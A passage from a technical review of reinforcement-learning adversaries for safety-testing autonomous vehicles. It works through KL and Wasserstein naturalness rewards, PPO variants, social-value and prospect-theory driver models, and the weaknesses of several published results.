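The first two terms form the adversarial reward. $c_t$ is the share of the gap to the vehicle under test that the adversary has closed, so halving the gap adds 0.5. $h_t$ is 1 if the adversary hits the vehicle under test, −1 if it hits any other vehicle, and 0 otherwise. The naturalness reward $n_t$ depends on $\mathrm{KL}_t$, which measures how far the adversary's policy is from the prior in the current situation. This reward is 1 if the two policies agree exactly and 0 if $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is 25 or more.

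The gap term helps at the start of training by rewarding the adversary for getting closer to the vehicle under test. An untrained adversary may drive for a long time without hitting anything, and a reward for collisions alone would give PPO nothing to learn from. Rewards based on distance are common in this field. *Dynasto* (2026) uses one to train an adversary in highway-env, though it counts only collisions that pass a validity test.

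Hao and colleagues' collision term has no such test. The adversary earns a reward of 1 whether it merges and brakes so that the vehicle under test runs into it or swerves into that vehicle's side. Only the naturalness reward can make the first manoeuvre score higher than the second.

### KL divergence in one step of driving

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or **KL divergence**, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over actions $a$, with densities $p$ and $q$, it is

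$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,da.$$

One could estimate the divergence by drawing many actions from $P$ and averaging the logarithm of how many times more probable each is under $P$ than under $Q$. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the distributions. Hao and colleagues put the human prior first and the adversary second.

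If both policies choose acceleration from a bell curve (a normal distribution), the integral has a simple solution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\log\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P}+\frac{\sigma_P^2+(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_Q^2}-\frac12.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose the adversary has just merged in front of the vehicle under test. The human prior over acceleration has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², written $N(0,1)$. The adversary brakes at about 4 m/s² with the same standard deviation, so its distribution is $N(-4,1)$. The divergence is $4^2/2=8$, the naturalness reward is $(25-8)/25=0.68$, and its contribution to the total reward is $0.02\times0.68=0.0136$.

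Perfectly natural driving would have contributed 0.02, so the hard braking reduces the adversary's reward by 0.0064. The adversary could make up for that by closing 0.64 per cent of the gap, or about 13 centimetres of a 20-metre gap.

The penalty also depends on how much the prior's actions vary. The table shows the same calculation for other standard deviations, with the prior and the adversary sharing the same value each time.

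| Standard deviation (m/s²) | KL divergence | Naturalness reward | Contribution to total reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.0136 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.0184 |

Braking at 4 m/s² can therefore earn anywhere from none to almost all of the naturalness reward, depending on the prior's spread. This would be reasonable if the spread matched the variety of human driving, but GAIL can lose some of that variety through mode collapse. The prior would then be too narrow, and the adversary would lose reward for actions that some human drivers take.

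Steering also adds to the divergence. If a policy chooses acceleration and steering independently, their divergences are summed. Suppose the prior keeps the wheels within about 0.02 radians of straight ahead, while the adversary, with the same spread, steers 0.1 radians to one side. The steering divergence is then 12.5. Adding the divergence of 8 from the braking in the example gives a total of 20.5 and a naturalness reward of 0.18.

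### What a weight of 0.02 can do

The adversary loses at most 0.02 per step by driving unnaturally. Suppose it acts ten times a second and has a discount factor of 0.99. If it stops driving like a human altogether for three seconds, it loses at most 0.52 in discounted reward. A collision at the end of those three seconds adds 0.74, and the adversary also earns reward for closing the gap on the way, so driving unnaturally can increase its total reward.

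But if collisions end the episode, the naturalness reward acts as a survival bonus, like GAIL's own reward, because it is never negative. With the same discount factor, ten more seconds of perfectly natural driving are worth 1.27, more than the 1 for hitting the vehicle under test immediately. With a discount factor of 0.95, they are worth only 0.40. The same weight of 0.02 can therefore discourage collisions strongly or hardly at all, depending on the discount factor and the length of the episode.

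Using the KL divergence as a reward causes a further difficulty with PPO. The divergence compares two whole distributions, so in a given situation it has the same value whichever action the adversary samples. A reward that is the same for every action cancels out of the advantage that PPO uses to update the policy. If the divergence enters only as a reward, the adversary cannot learn directly from it to brake more gently in the current situation. It can only learn to favour actions that lead to situations where its policy is already close to the prior.

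There are two ways around this. One is to reward the action itself, for instance by the logarithm of its probability under the prior. The other is to put the divergence in PPO's objective, outside the reward, so that each gradient step pulls the adversary's distribution towards the prior's. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) uses the second method for ordinary driving, weighting the usual PPO loss by $1-\lambda$ and the divergence from a cloned human policy by $\lambda$.

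In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) tried both routes, also for ordinary traffic. They trained a policy by **self-play**, in which copies of one policy drive among each other, and used a larger model trained on recordings as the standard of human driving. They scored realism from 0 to 1 by comparing simulated drives with recorded ones, using the metric from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge.

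| Training signal | Realism score | Change in position error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | – |
| Goal reward and probability of each action under the human model | 0.69 | +46% |
| Goal reward and KL divergence | 0.73 | −72% |

The reward for probable actions reduced the variety of the driving, because the policy could maximise it by always choosing the most common human action. The formula for the divergence shows why the other method avoided this. With the policy $\pi$ first and the human model $\pi_H$ second,

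$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H)=-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\pi_H(a\mid s)\big].$$

Minimising the second term alone is the same as rewarding probable actions. The first term adds a reward for entropy, so a policy that always does the same thing earns less.

### Which policy comes first

Chang and colleagues put the learned policy first in the divergence, whereas Hao and colleagues put the human prior first. The order makes no difference for two bell curves of equal width, so the braking example gives 8 either way. The order matters when the adversary's actions are more varied than the prior's.

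Let the prior be $N(0,1)$ again, and let the adversary choose from $N(0,9)$, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3 m/s². The adversary brakes harder than 4 m/s² in about 9 per cent of steps, and the prior in about one step out of 30,000. With the prior first, the divergence is

$$\log 3+\frac{1}{18}-\frac12\approx0.65.$$

With the adversary first, it is

$$-\log 3+\frac{9}{2}-\frac12\approx2.90.$$

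The first calculation averages over actions drawn from the human prior. Most of these are gentle, and the adversary also chooses gentle actions fairly often, so the difference looks small. The second averages over the adversary's actions, including the violent ones, which are extremely improbable under the prior.

In machine learning, KL divergence is called forward KL when the reference distribution comes first and reverse KL when the learned policy does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that forward KL encourages a model to cover everything the reference does. Reverse KL lets the model reproduce one thing the reference does and leave out the rest. Four examples show what this means for an adversarial vehicle.

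| What the adversary does | KL (human, adversary) | KL (adversary, human) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brakes 4 m/s² harder than the prior on average | 8 | 8 |
| Has the prior's average acceleration but three times its spread | 0.65 | 2.90 |
| Copies the prior in 90% of steps and brakes at about 8 m/s² in the rest | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| Always cuts in where the prior does so 1% of the time | Infinite | 4.6 |

The last two rows matter most for testing. In the third row, the adversary makes an emergency stop for no reason in one step out of ten. With Hao and colleagues' order, it still gets a naturalness reward of more than 0.99. In the fourth, it does something that people do, but far more often. It gets no naturalness reward because it never does the other things that people do in that situation. With the order reversed, it would get 0.82.

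This is close to the opposite of what testers want from an adversary. They want dangerous behaviour that is rare but human, without behaviour that no person shows. The reverse order suits that aim better. Its weakness is that the adversary may learn only one kind of cut-in, but testers can respond by training several adversaries. An ordinary PPO policy with a single bell curve cannot reproduce the third row exactly, but it can widen its curve, as in the second row, and the forward order penalises that only lightly.

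The forward order makes more sense when the aim is to preserve normal driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) used it to adapt a policy from Boston to Singapore. The policy had to learn to drive on the left without forgetting how people drive in general, and the forward order penalises the loss of common human actions. *Human-compatible driving partners* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky) had used the same order for a similar purpose.

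None of these studies directly compares the two orders for adversarial vehicles. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares them, but for language models that solve mathematical problems. The reverse order worked better there, probably because the forward order kept the model's output more varied than was useful. Too much variety could also be a problem for an adversary, but a result on mathematical problems is weak evidence about driving.

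### How well a prior keeps driving humanlike

Self-play experiments give better evidence that a prior can work. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained with and without a human prior became about equally good at reaching their goals, but the policy without the prior diverged further from human driving throughout training.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Singapore. Their policy received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The divergence had a weight of 0.08 in the objective. They measured success by the share of drives that reached the goal, and realism on the same Waymo scale.

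| Policy | Reached goal | Realism score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cloned from Boston drivers, no adaptation | 42% | 0.680 |
| Cloned from Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| Adapted by self-play with the Boston prior | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers, with actions simplified for the simulator | 88% | 0.806 |

Self-play without a prior reached its goals almost every time, but its realism stopped improving at a lower level. The difference was clearest in speed and acceleration.

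Combining a task reward with the prior is harder for an adversary. A reward for reaching a destination safely reflects much the same aims as those of the recorded drivers, so it mostly favours the same behaviour as the prior. Wang and colleagues could therefore raise the success rate by 7 percentage points while reducing realism by only 0.012. An adversarial vehicle has to depart from the prior when it endangers the vehicle under test, because nearly all recorded drivers avoid collisions.

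A weak prior is also a bigger problem for an adversary. Chang and colleagues obtained a realism score of about 0.73 even when the human model they used as a standard scored only 0.64. Their policy could improve on the model because it also lost reward for collisions and for leaving the road. An adversary's reward does not correct the prior in this way, because the adversary can exploit any mistake in the prior that brings the two cars closer together.

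### Fewer collisions with the prior

Hao and colleagues compared their adversary with one that PPO had trained without the prior. Across 2,000 simulations, the adversary with the prior hit the vehicle under test in 42.17 per cent of runs, and the one without it did so in 62.84 per cent. The prior therefore reduced the collision rate by about a third. A tester who wanted 100 collisions would need about 237 runs with the prior and 159 without.

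Some loss of collisions is expected, because the adversary now has two aims. The loss could be an improvement if the missing collisions were mostly crude ramming. Suppose a collision is useful if it looks like something a person might cause, and that 80 per cent of collisions with the prior are useful but only 50 per cent of those without it. Then 100 runs yield about 34 useful collisions with the prior and 31 without. The prior yields more useful collisions whenever the useful share without it is less than about two-thirds of the useful share with it. Human judges could estimate these shares by watching a sample of the collisions.

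Collisions may have dropped because the adversary learned to drive more like a person, or because it put off some collisions to keep collecting the naturalness reward. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the naturalness reward with a constant bonus of the same average size. If collisions fell just as much, the prior would not be the reason. Some of the remaining collisions may be imitation errors, which researchers could check by running the adversary with the prior alone.

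Hao and colleagues also compared acceleration, steering and lane changes. They report "45 times more lane changes", but this is incorrect. The two counts are 2,155 and 2,109, a difference of 46, or about 2 per cent, which is too small to tell us much about either policy.

### Where the 44 per cent comes from

The 44 per cent gain refers to a score that combines naturalness with **adversariality**, a measure of how much the adversary endangers the vehicle under test. The published figures follow if the two have equal weight and adversariality $A$ is first rescaled to $(1+A)/2$:

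$$\text{score}=\frac12N+\frac12\cdot\frac{1+A}{2},$$

where $N$ is naturalness. Rescaling is a reasonable step in itself. Adversariality can be negative, since the adversary loses 1 for hitting other vehicles, and the formula moves it from a scale of −1 to 1 onto a scale of 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Score with the prior | Baseline score | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NGSIM | 0.77 | 0.535 | +44% |
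| INTERACTION | 0.765 | 0.755 | +1% |

The headline figure therefore comes from NGSIM alone. On INTERACTION, the two methods score almost the same, but only with rescaling. The adversary with the prior has a naturalness of 0.77 and an adversariality of 0.52, while the baseline has 0.56 and 0.90. The simple averages are 0.645 with the prior and 0.73 for the baseline, so without rescaling the prior lowers the score by about 12 per cent.

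Rescaling changes the result because it halves every difference in adversariality. The formula is the same as

$$\text{score}=0.5N+0.25A+0.25,$$

in which a point of naturalness counts twice as much as a point of adversariality. On INTERACTION, the prior gains 0.21 in naturalness and loses 0.38 in adversariality. Halving the loss to 0.19 is just enough to turn a clear defeat into a narrow win. Without rescaling, naturalness would have to make up more than 64 per cent of the score for the prior to come out ahead.

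The constant 0.25 also affects the percentages. It adds the same amount to both scores, so it does not change which method is better. Without it, the scores on NGSIM become 0.52 and 0.285, and the gain rises from 44 to 82 per cent. Neither percentage means much, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

The prior remains ahead on NGSIM without rescaling, provided that naturalness lies between 0 and 1 and adversariality between −1 and 1. This is evidence of a better compromise on one of the two datasets. But "efficiency" suggests that testers would find more failures for the same effort, and the collision rates suggest the opposite.

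### One weight gives one compromise

A single score doesn't show the trade-off between danger and realism, and neither do results for a single weight. With a weight of 0.02, Hao and colleagues obtained an adversary that is more natural and less dangerous than their baseline, but the compromise would have been different with another weight. Two methods are easier to compare if researchers plot danger against realism for many weights. One method is then clearly better if it causes more collisions at every level of realism.

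Wang and colleagues saved many versions of the policy during training, averaged results over five runs, and reported the versions that no other version beat on both success and realism. These form a **Pareto frontier**, from which an engineer can choose. For an adversary, success would mean endangering the vehicle under test.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to adversarial traffic. Its method mixes the parameters of trained models in a proportion that the tester sets at test time, without retraining. As the adversarial share increases, the collision rate rises smoothly and the driving moves further from the natural data. In one example, the increase turns a car that follows its lane into one that cuts in very aggressively or brakes suddenly. Testers can therefore start with mild encounters and increase the difficulty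 until the vehicle under test fails.

Newer methods still face a conflict between causing collisions and driving realistically. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) generates adversarial paths with a diffusion model and guidance from a vision-language model. Its paths have a realistic shape, but its motion is less realistic than that of some competing methods. *CrashDiffuser* attributes this to the fact that when the vehicle under test can react, causing a collision often takes stronger acceleration, braking or steering than ordinary traffic contains. If the vehicle under test brakes early, the adversary has to do something more extreme to hit it, so attacks on better drivers are less natural.

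Realism scores also need checking. Chang and colleagues describe a simulated car that got a low score for its use of the road because it drove straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park, although both were legal. Where sensor noise made a recorded car seem to hit something or leave the road, a simulated car scored better if it did the same. *RCG* (2025) measures realism with Wasserstein distances between generated and real motion, and calls them a rough proxy. Scoring naturalness against a GAIL prior has a similar weakness, since it measures agreement with one trained network.

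### A stand-in driver, silent traffic and unlimited actions

Hao and colleagues tested their adversaries against a surrogate driver, so the 42.17 per cent may not carry over to a commercial system. The ranking of the two adversaries could also change. PPO without the prior may have learned a crude tactic that works on the surrogate but would fail against a system that watches for cars drifting towards its lane, in which case the adversary with the prior might cause more collisions. Testing both adversaries, without further training, against a few different driving systems would show whether the ranking holds.

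GAIL trained the prior among replayed vehicles that did not react, but in the adversarial stage the vehicle under test does react. It may brake to make room, and the adversary may slow down with it, leaving both cars driving slowly on a fast road. Such situations were rare in the prior's training. The prior will still produce a bell curve for acceleration, but that curve is a guess, so a divergence of 5 or 20 from it does not measure how human the adversary's driving is.

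Training among replayed cars, which never give way, may also have made the prior too cautious. In real traffic, a driver can move into a small gap because the driver behind will slow down. Among replayed cars, the same move is more likely to end in a collision, which GAIL discourages. The prior would then treat an ordinary assertive merge as unnatural. Training it with PS-GAIL, in which the surrounding cars also learn and react, should reduce both problems.

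Hao and colleagues did not constrain the adversary's action space, so the naturalness reward has to keep the driving physically plausible as well as human. It is badly suited to this because it cannot fall below zero. With the prior at $N(0,1)$ and an adversary of equal spread, the reward reaches zero at a divergence of 25, when the adversary brakes at about 7 m/s², which a good car can do on a dry road. Braking at 12 m/s² is beyond ordinary tyres, yet it also earns zero. A fixed limit on acceleration and steering, like the ones in Acero or in Xiong and colleagues' controller, would easily exclude impossible manoeuvres, and the prior would then only have to measure how human the possible ones are.

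## Modelling the adversary's social preferences and sense of risk

A naturalness reward keeps an adversarial vehicle close to ordinary driving, but it does not model why a person would drive dangerously. Two groups of researchers have taken explanations for this from behavioural science. *Generative Modeling of Adversarial Lane-Change Scenario* adds to GAIL the assumption that aggressive drivers want other drivers to do badly. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, use reinforcement learning without demonstrations to model a driver who wants to avoid a crash but misjudges how likely it is.

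### Which lane changes count as dangerous

The lane-change paper trains in the same two stages as Hao and colleagues, GAIL and then PPO, and uses the same two datasets, NGSIM and INTERACTION. It changes the demonstrations, the PPO update, the measure of closeness to the prior and the reward.

The paper looks for hazardous behaviour in the two datasets. Its extraction program matches each car to a lane, frame by frame. If the lane number has changed since the previous frame and both lanes are near the car, the program records a lane change, along with the cars in front and behind in both lanes. The researchers then clean and normalise the data.

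The algorithm as printed has no test for danger, such as a threshold for the gap, the time to collision or the braking of the car behind, so it selects every lane change, even on an empty road. The paper's point that lane changes cause many crashes, including 830 in New South Wales in 2019, does not show that the average lane change is dangerous. The cleaning step could include a further filter, but the paper does not describe one.

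GAIL matches the frequencies in its data, so a policy trained on all lane changes should change lane far more often than ordinary drivers do, but about as gently. The limit of 2 seconds per lane change that Xiong and colleagues used is a crude test of urgency, but it excludes slow ones. The extraction program already finds the cars needed for a better test. It could use the gap and closing speed of the car behind in the new lane to calculate how hard that car must brake, then keep only the lane changes that require the hardest braking.

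### A small leak in PPO and a periodic reset

PPO's clipped objective becomes flat once an action is, say, 20 per cent more probable than before. Han, Afifi and colleagues (2024), in *Leaky PPO*, identify this loss of gradient as a weakness of clipping. Leaky PPO gives the flat part a slight slope by replacing the fixed limits $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ with

$$l=\alpha\rho+(1-\alpha)(1-\epsilon),\qquad u=\alpha\rho+(1-\alpha)(1+\epsilon),$$

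where $\rho$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The lane-change paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.01. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a successful action that has become 50 per cent more probable has its advantage multiplied by 1.203 instead of 1.2. The slope there is 1 per cent of what it would be without clipping.

The paper overstates the problem with ordinary clipping when it argues that the policy is left unable to improve further. The flat part of the clipped objective protects the policy from large changes and lasts for only one round of training. The ratio starts again from 1 in the next round, so an action can become another 20 per cent more probable. After five rounds it could be about 2.5 times as probable as at the start. A leak of 1 per cent probably adds little to that.

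The researchers also reset the last three layers of the network to random values every 1,000 iterations, because networks tend to fit their earliest experience too closely. For example, an adversary that learns early to swerve into the side of the vehicle under test may never try a cut-in. The reset erases the learned choice of action but keeps the earlier layers, which may have learned to recognise useful quantities such as closing speed. The network then relearns using a buffer of up to 100,000 stored experiences.

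PPO normally discards its driving data after each round, because its update is designed for data from the most recent policy. The paper does not explain how it adapts PPO to older data. Resetting also makes the adversary's performance depend on when the researchers save the policy, because the adversary drives more or less at random just after a reset.

### Wasserstein distance in place of KL divergence

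To measure how far the adversary is from the human driving prior, the paper replaces KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, the effort of reshaping one distribution into the other. For two bell curves over a single action, the squared distance is

$$W^2=(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2+(\sigma_P-\sigma_Q)^2,$$

and the naturalness reward is

$$n=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{0.9-W^2}{0.9},\,0,\,1\Big).$$

In the hard-braking example with a KL divergence of 8, the prior is $N(0,1)$ and the adversary's distribution is $N(-4,1)$. The squared Wasserstein distance between them is 16, far above the threshold of 0.9, so the naturalness reward is zero. Under the KL reward of Hao and colleagues, the reward for the same braking was still 0.68.

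However, this result depends on the units. Programs often scale every action to between −1 and 1 before a network uses it. The paper gives maximum actions of $\pi/4$ and 5, presumably radians of steering and m/s² of acceleration, but not the scale on which it calculates the distance. The table compares the results for scaled and unscaled actions, with standard deviations of 1 m/s² for acceleration and 0.02 radians for steering in both policies.

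| Departure from the prior | KL | $W^2$, physical units | Reward | $W^2$, scaled | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Braking 1 m/s² harder | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Braking 4 m/s² harder | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Steering 0.1 radians to one side | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| Steering $\pi/4$ radians (45°) to one side | 771 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |

If actions were measured in physical units, the adversary would lose its whole naturalness reward for braking slightly harder but keep almost a third of it while steering as sharply as it can, giving it a strong incentive to attack by swerving. Scaling the actions ranks these deviations more sensibly. KL divergence doesn't depend on the choice of units because it compares each shift with the spread of the prior.

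Ignoring the prior's spread has advantages too. A shift of 4 m/s² gives a squared Wasserstein distance of 16 whether the common standard deviation is 0.5 or 2, while the KL divergence falls from 32 to 2. A prior made too narrow by mode collapse therefore does less harm with Wasserstein distance. But human driving varies more in some situations than in others, and Wasserstein distance does not account for this.

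Wasserstein distance also doesn't depend on which policy comes first. An adversary with the human prior's average acceleration but three times its spread has a squared distance of 4 from the prior, enough to lose the whole reward in physical units. KL divergence penalised this adversary only lightly when the prior came first. However, a reward based on Wasserstein distance still cancels out of PPO's advantage for the current step.

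### An angle between selfishness and spite

**Social value orientation** describes how much people care about their own outcomes compared with those of others. Psychologists represent it by an angle $\phi$. In the standard form, a person with this angle values an outcome at

$$U=R_{\text{own}}\cos\phi+R_{\text{other}}\sin\phi,$$

where $R_{\text{own}}$ is what the person gains and $R_{\text{other}}$ is what the other person gains. Consider a cut-in that saves the adversarial vehicle 2 seconds and costs the vehicle under test 3 seconds.

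| Angle | What the driver cares about | Value of the cut-in |
|---:|---|---:|
| 45° | Both drivers' gains equally | −0.7 |
| 0° | Only their own gain | 2.0 |
| −45° | Their own gain and the other's loss equally | 3.5 |
| −90° | Only the other's loss | 3.0 |

The lane-change paper sets the angle to −45°, which describes a competitive driver. Such a driver would lose 2 seconds to delay somebody else by 3, which a purely selfish driver would never do.

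The reward in the paper's first version, of March 2025, does not carry out this idea. As printed, it is

$$R_{\mathrm{SVO}}=w_1\,v\cos\phi+w_2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sin\phi,$$

with the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the ratio 6 to 4. The sum runs over the other road users but contains nothing about them. Each one adds $\sin(-45°)\approx-0.71$ to it, whether it drives on undisturbed or has to brake to a halt. For a given number of vehicles the sum is constant, so it cannot teach the adversary to treat anyone worse. At most, it could encourage the adversary to end the episode early, because the constant is negative.

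The remaining term rewards the speed $v$ of what the paper calls the "ego vehicle". This makes sense if the ego vehicle is the adversarial vehicle. If it is the vehicle under test, the adversary gets a higher reward for letting its target drive fast.

The formula is probably missing a factor, such as each vehicle's own speed. With that factor, an angle of −45° would reward the adversary for slowing down every nearby vehicle. This reward would still not single out the vehicle under test, which the paper targets with a separate adversarial reward for closing the gap and causing a collision, much like the one Hao and colleagues used.

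### Curves, ablations and a 5 per cent rise

The researchers compared their method with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, TRPO and SAC. Their adversary reached a higher adversarial reward, and did so earlier in training. It also earned more when trained on the extracted lane changes than on the original datasets. In **ablations**, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes, the reward fell without the leak, the resets or the Wasserstein distance. The paper presents all these results only as curves, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

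A bigger problem is that the adversarial reward used as the measure in these comparisons includes the social value term, which as printed depends on speed. An adversary could therefore score higher by driving faster, without endangering the vehicle under test more often. The score also leaves out the naturalness reward.

In one ablation, removing the Wasserstein distance surprisingly lowered the adversarial reward. It should have raised the reward, because staying close to human driving should restrain an attacker, and a human-driving prior did reduce collisions in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. The result would be easier to understand if the researchers had replaced the distance with another measure, such as KL divergence.

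The only numerical result is that adding social value orientation raised the researchers' own dangerousness score by 5 per cent. The score runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous) and combines collision rate, distance, steadiness of acceleration and plausibility of the path, with a penalty for extreme driving. The researchers do not publish the weights. The printed formula subtracts the combined terms from a constant, so a higher collision rate would lower the score unless its weight is negative.

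A 5 per cent rise in such a score could mean more collisions, smaller gaps or rougher acceleration. The abstract claims improvements in collision rate, acceleration and lane changes, but the results do not report figures for each separately. Even if the rise is a real increase in danger, the reward for speed could explain it without any competitive motive.

### A driver who misjudges the risk

Liu and colleagues reverse the usual cut-in by having the vehicle under test change lanes. It comes up behind a slow car and moves into the next lane, where the adversarial vehicle is approaching from behind at higher speed. The adversary drives straight and controls only its acceleration. It can brake, hold its speed or accelerate into the space that the vehicle under test is moving into.

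A standard adversary would earn 1 for a collision and −1 otherwise. Liu and colleagues use this hostile driver as a baseline, but they object that much of its driving is too aggressive to represent real traffic. Their own adversary has the aims of a normal driver, who wants to drive fast and avoid collisions. Its reward is

$$r=0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}+0.5\,c,$$

where $c$ is 1 without a collision and −1 with one.

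The danger is meant to come from cumulative prospect theory, a theory of how people make decisions under risk that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It changes an ordinary calculation of expected reward by assuming that people value gains and losses on a curve instead of at their actual size, and that they act as if some probabilities were higher or lower than they are.

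In the simplest case, an action leads to a loss of size $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to a gain of size $G$. With the settings that Liu and colleagues chose, its value is

$$V=w(1-p)\,G^{0.88}-w(p)\,L^{0.88}.$$

The exponent makes each further unit of gain or loss count slightly less than the one before. A gain of 10 is worth about 7.6 times as much as a gain of 1. The theory also allows for loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, but Liu and colleagues switched this off to keep the adversary from driving too cautiously. (Their general formula subtracts losses that already have a minus sign, which would turn crashes into gains. This is presumably a misprint.)

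The function $w$ distorts the probabilities:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\eta}}{\big(p^{\eta}+(1-p)^{\eta}\big)^{1/\eta}}.$$

At $\eta=1$ there is no distortion. Liu and colleagues tested adversaries with $\eta=0.9$, which they describe as sufficiently aware of risk, and with $\eta=0.1$, which they describe as insufficiently aware.

| True probability of a collision | Weight at $\eta=0.9$ | Weight at $\eta=0.1$ |
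|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.48% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.18% |
| 90% | 87% | 0.30% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At $\eta=0.1$, a 90 per cent chance of a crash is weighted as if it were about 0.3 per cent. This produces the recklessness Liu and colleagues wanted, but a 50 per cent chance of a crash also carries less weight than a 1 per cent chance, so the driver would worry less as the danger rose from 1 to 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues state that the weighting always increases with probability, and they base their argument for stable training on this claim, which is false at $\eta=0.1$. The setting is also unrealistic for a typical person, since Tversky and Kahneman estimated values between about 0.6 and 0.7 from people's choices.

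The formula also shrinks uncertain gains. Suppose braking always leads to an outcome worth 1, while accelerating leads to a crash worth −1 nine times out of ten and to an outcome worth 2 otherwise. Accelerating has a value of about −0.65 at $\eta=0.9$ and about 0 at $\eta=0.1$. Misjudging the risk makes accelerating look less bad, but braking is still better. An adversary with these preferences should take the gamble only if its other options are also poor. If each acceleration has only one possible result, $\eta$ has no effect.

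### Collisions by starting position

Liu and colleagues trained the adversary with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose policy outputs a single acceleration for each situation instead of a distribution over accelerations. They adapted DDPG to learn values from prospect theory. At each step, the program tries the chosen acceleration ten times, sorts the outcomes from worst to best and weights them by the theory's formula. Training covered 16,000 combinations of the adversary's starting speed, its distance from the vehicle under test and $\eta$.

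For the tests, they connected simulated traffic to a hardware-in-the-loop platform, which combines physical hardware with simulation. A surrogate driver controlled the vehicle under test, with another DDPG policy deciding when to change lane and conventional controllers carrying out the manoeuvre. The vehicle always started at 20 m/s, and the adversary started up to 80 metres away at 20 to 30 m/s.

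Each adversary drove from the same 1,600 starting points, which the researchers divided into three zones. In the hesitant zone, the adversary is close and much faster, so a collision happens only if it brakes instead of passing. In the crazy zone, it is far away and only slightly faster, so it has to accelerate aggressively to cause a collision. The remaining starting points form the reasonable zone. The last column of the table below is calculated from the paper's zone percentages and totals.

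| Adversary | Hesitant zone | Reasonable zone | Crazy zone | Collisions | Share of collisions in reasonable zone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conservative | 56.7% | 2.3% | 0% | 168 | 6% |
| Hostile | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 1,392 | 31% |
| Prospect theory, $\eta=0.9$ | 11.9% | 31.3% | 0% | 167 | 80% |
| Prospect theory, $\eta=0.1$ | 2.7% | 68.6% | 2.5% | 323 | 91% |

Lowering $\eta$ roughly doubled the number of collisions and kept nearly all of them in the reasonable zone. The comparison with the conservative driver is less informative, because that driver was modelled without prospect theory and also had a larger penalty for collisions.

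The hostile adversary nevertheless caused more collisions in the reasonable zone, about 428 compared with 294. A tester who wanted only collisions from that zone could start the hostile adversary there and get one every time. Those collisions might look absurd, but the tester could not tell from the zones, which classify the starting positions and not the driving that followed.

In one of the paper's examples, the adversary starts 30 metres behind the vehicle under test, driving at 25 m/s while the other car drives at 20 m/s. It avoids a collision with $\eta=0.9$ but crashes with $\eta=0.1$. If the vehicle under test holds its speed, the adversary has 6 seconds before the gap closes and can avoid contact by braking at only 0.4 m/s². A person might crash from there because they were looking at a phone, but probably wouldn't crash by misjudging the risk with the other car in plain view.

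The adversary with $\eta=0.9$ also crashes in 10 per cent of all runs, although it weighs probabilities almost correctly. Its reward may be part of the reason. A collision at top speed gives a reward of $0.5-0.5=0$, so an adversary that crashes loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned. Repeating the experiment with the same reward but undistorted probabilities would show how many of the crashes are unrelated to the sense of risk.

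### Spite or misjudgement

A competitive driver and one who misjudges risk might make the same tight cut-in, then behave differently once the vehicle under test brakes to make room. The competitive driver may slow down too, because they value delaying the other car for its own sake. The driver who misjudges risk has got what they wanted and drives on. If a collision becomes certain, the weighting function gives it full weight again, so the driver who misjudges risk should brake. Whether the competitive driver brakes depends on how much they care about their own damage.

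Misjudgement seems to explain most ordinary crashes better than spite does, since few drivers want to crash, but spite fits road rage and deliberate obstruction. Neither model covers a driver who isn't looking, because both adversaries are given the exact positions and speeds of the cars.

GAIL requires no assumptions about drivers' motives. Given enough recorded examples, it can imitate an impatient driver whether that driver is spiteful or merely overconfident. A model of motives could help where examples run out, but only if its parameters describe real people. The values −45° and 0.1 were chosen by hand. The angle or $\eta$ could instead be estimated from recorded lane changes, by finding the value that best predicts what each driver did. The adversary could then be given the most aggressive values in the data.

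## Whether a generated crash is avoidable and how likely it is

An adversarial vehicle can drive as a person would and still cause a crash that the vehicle under test could not have avoided, or one that would be extremely rare in real traffic. Human likeness describes only how the adversary drives, whereas avoidability depends on how much room and time the vehicle under test has left, and likelihood depends on how often people get into that situation and act that way. Conversely, a car that zigzags between lanes 200 metres ahead is not driving like normal traffic, but any competent driver can avoid it.

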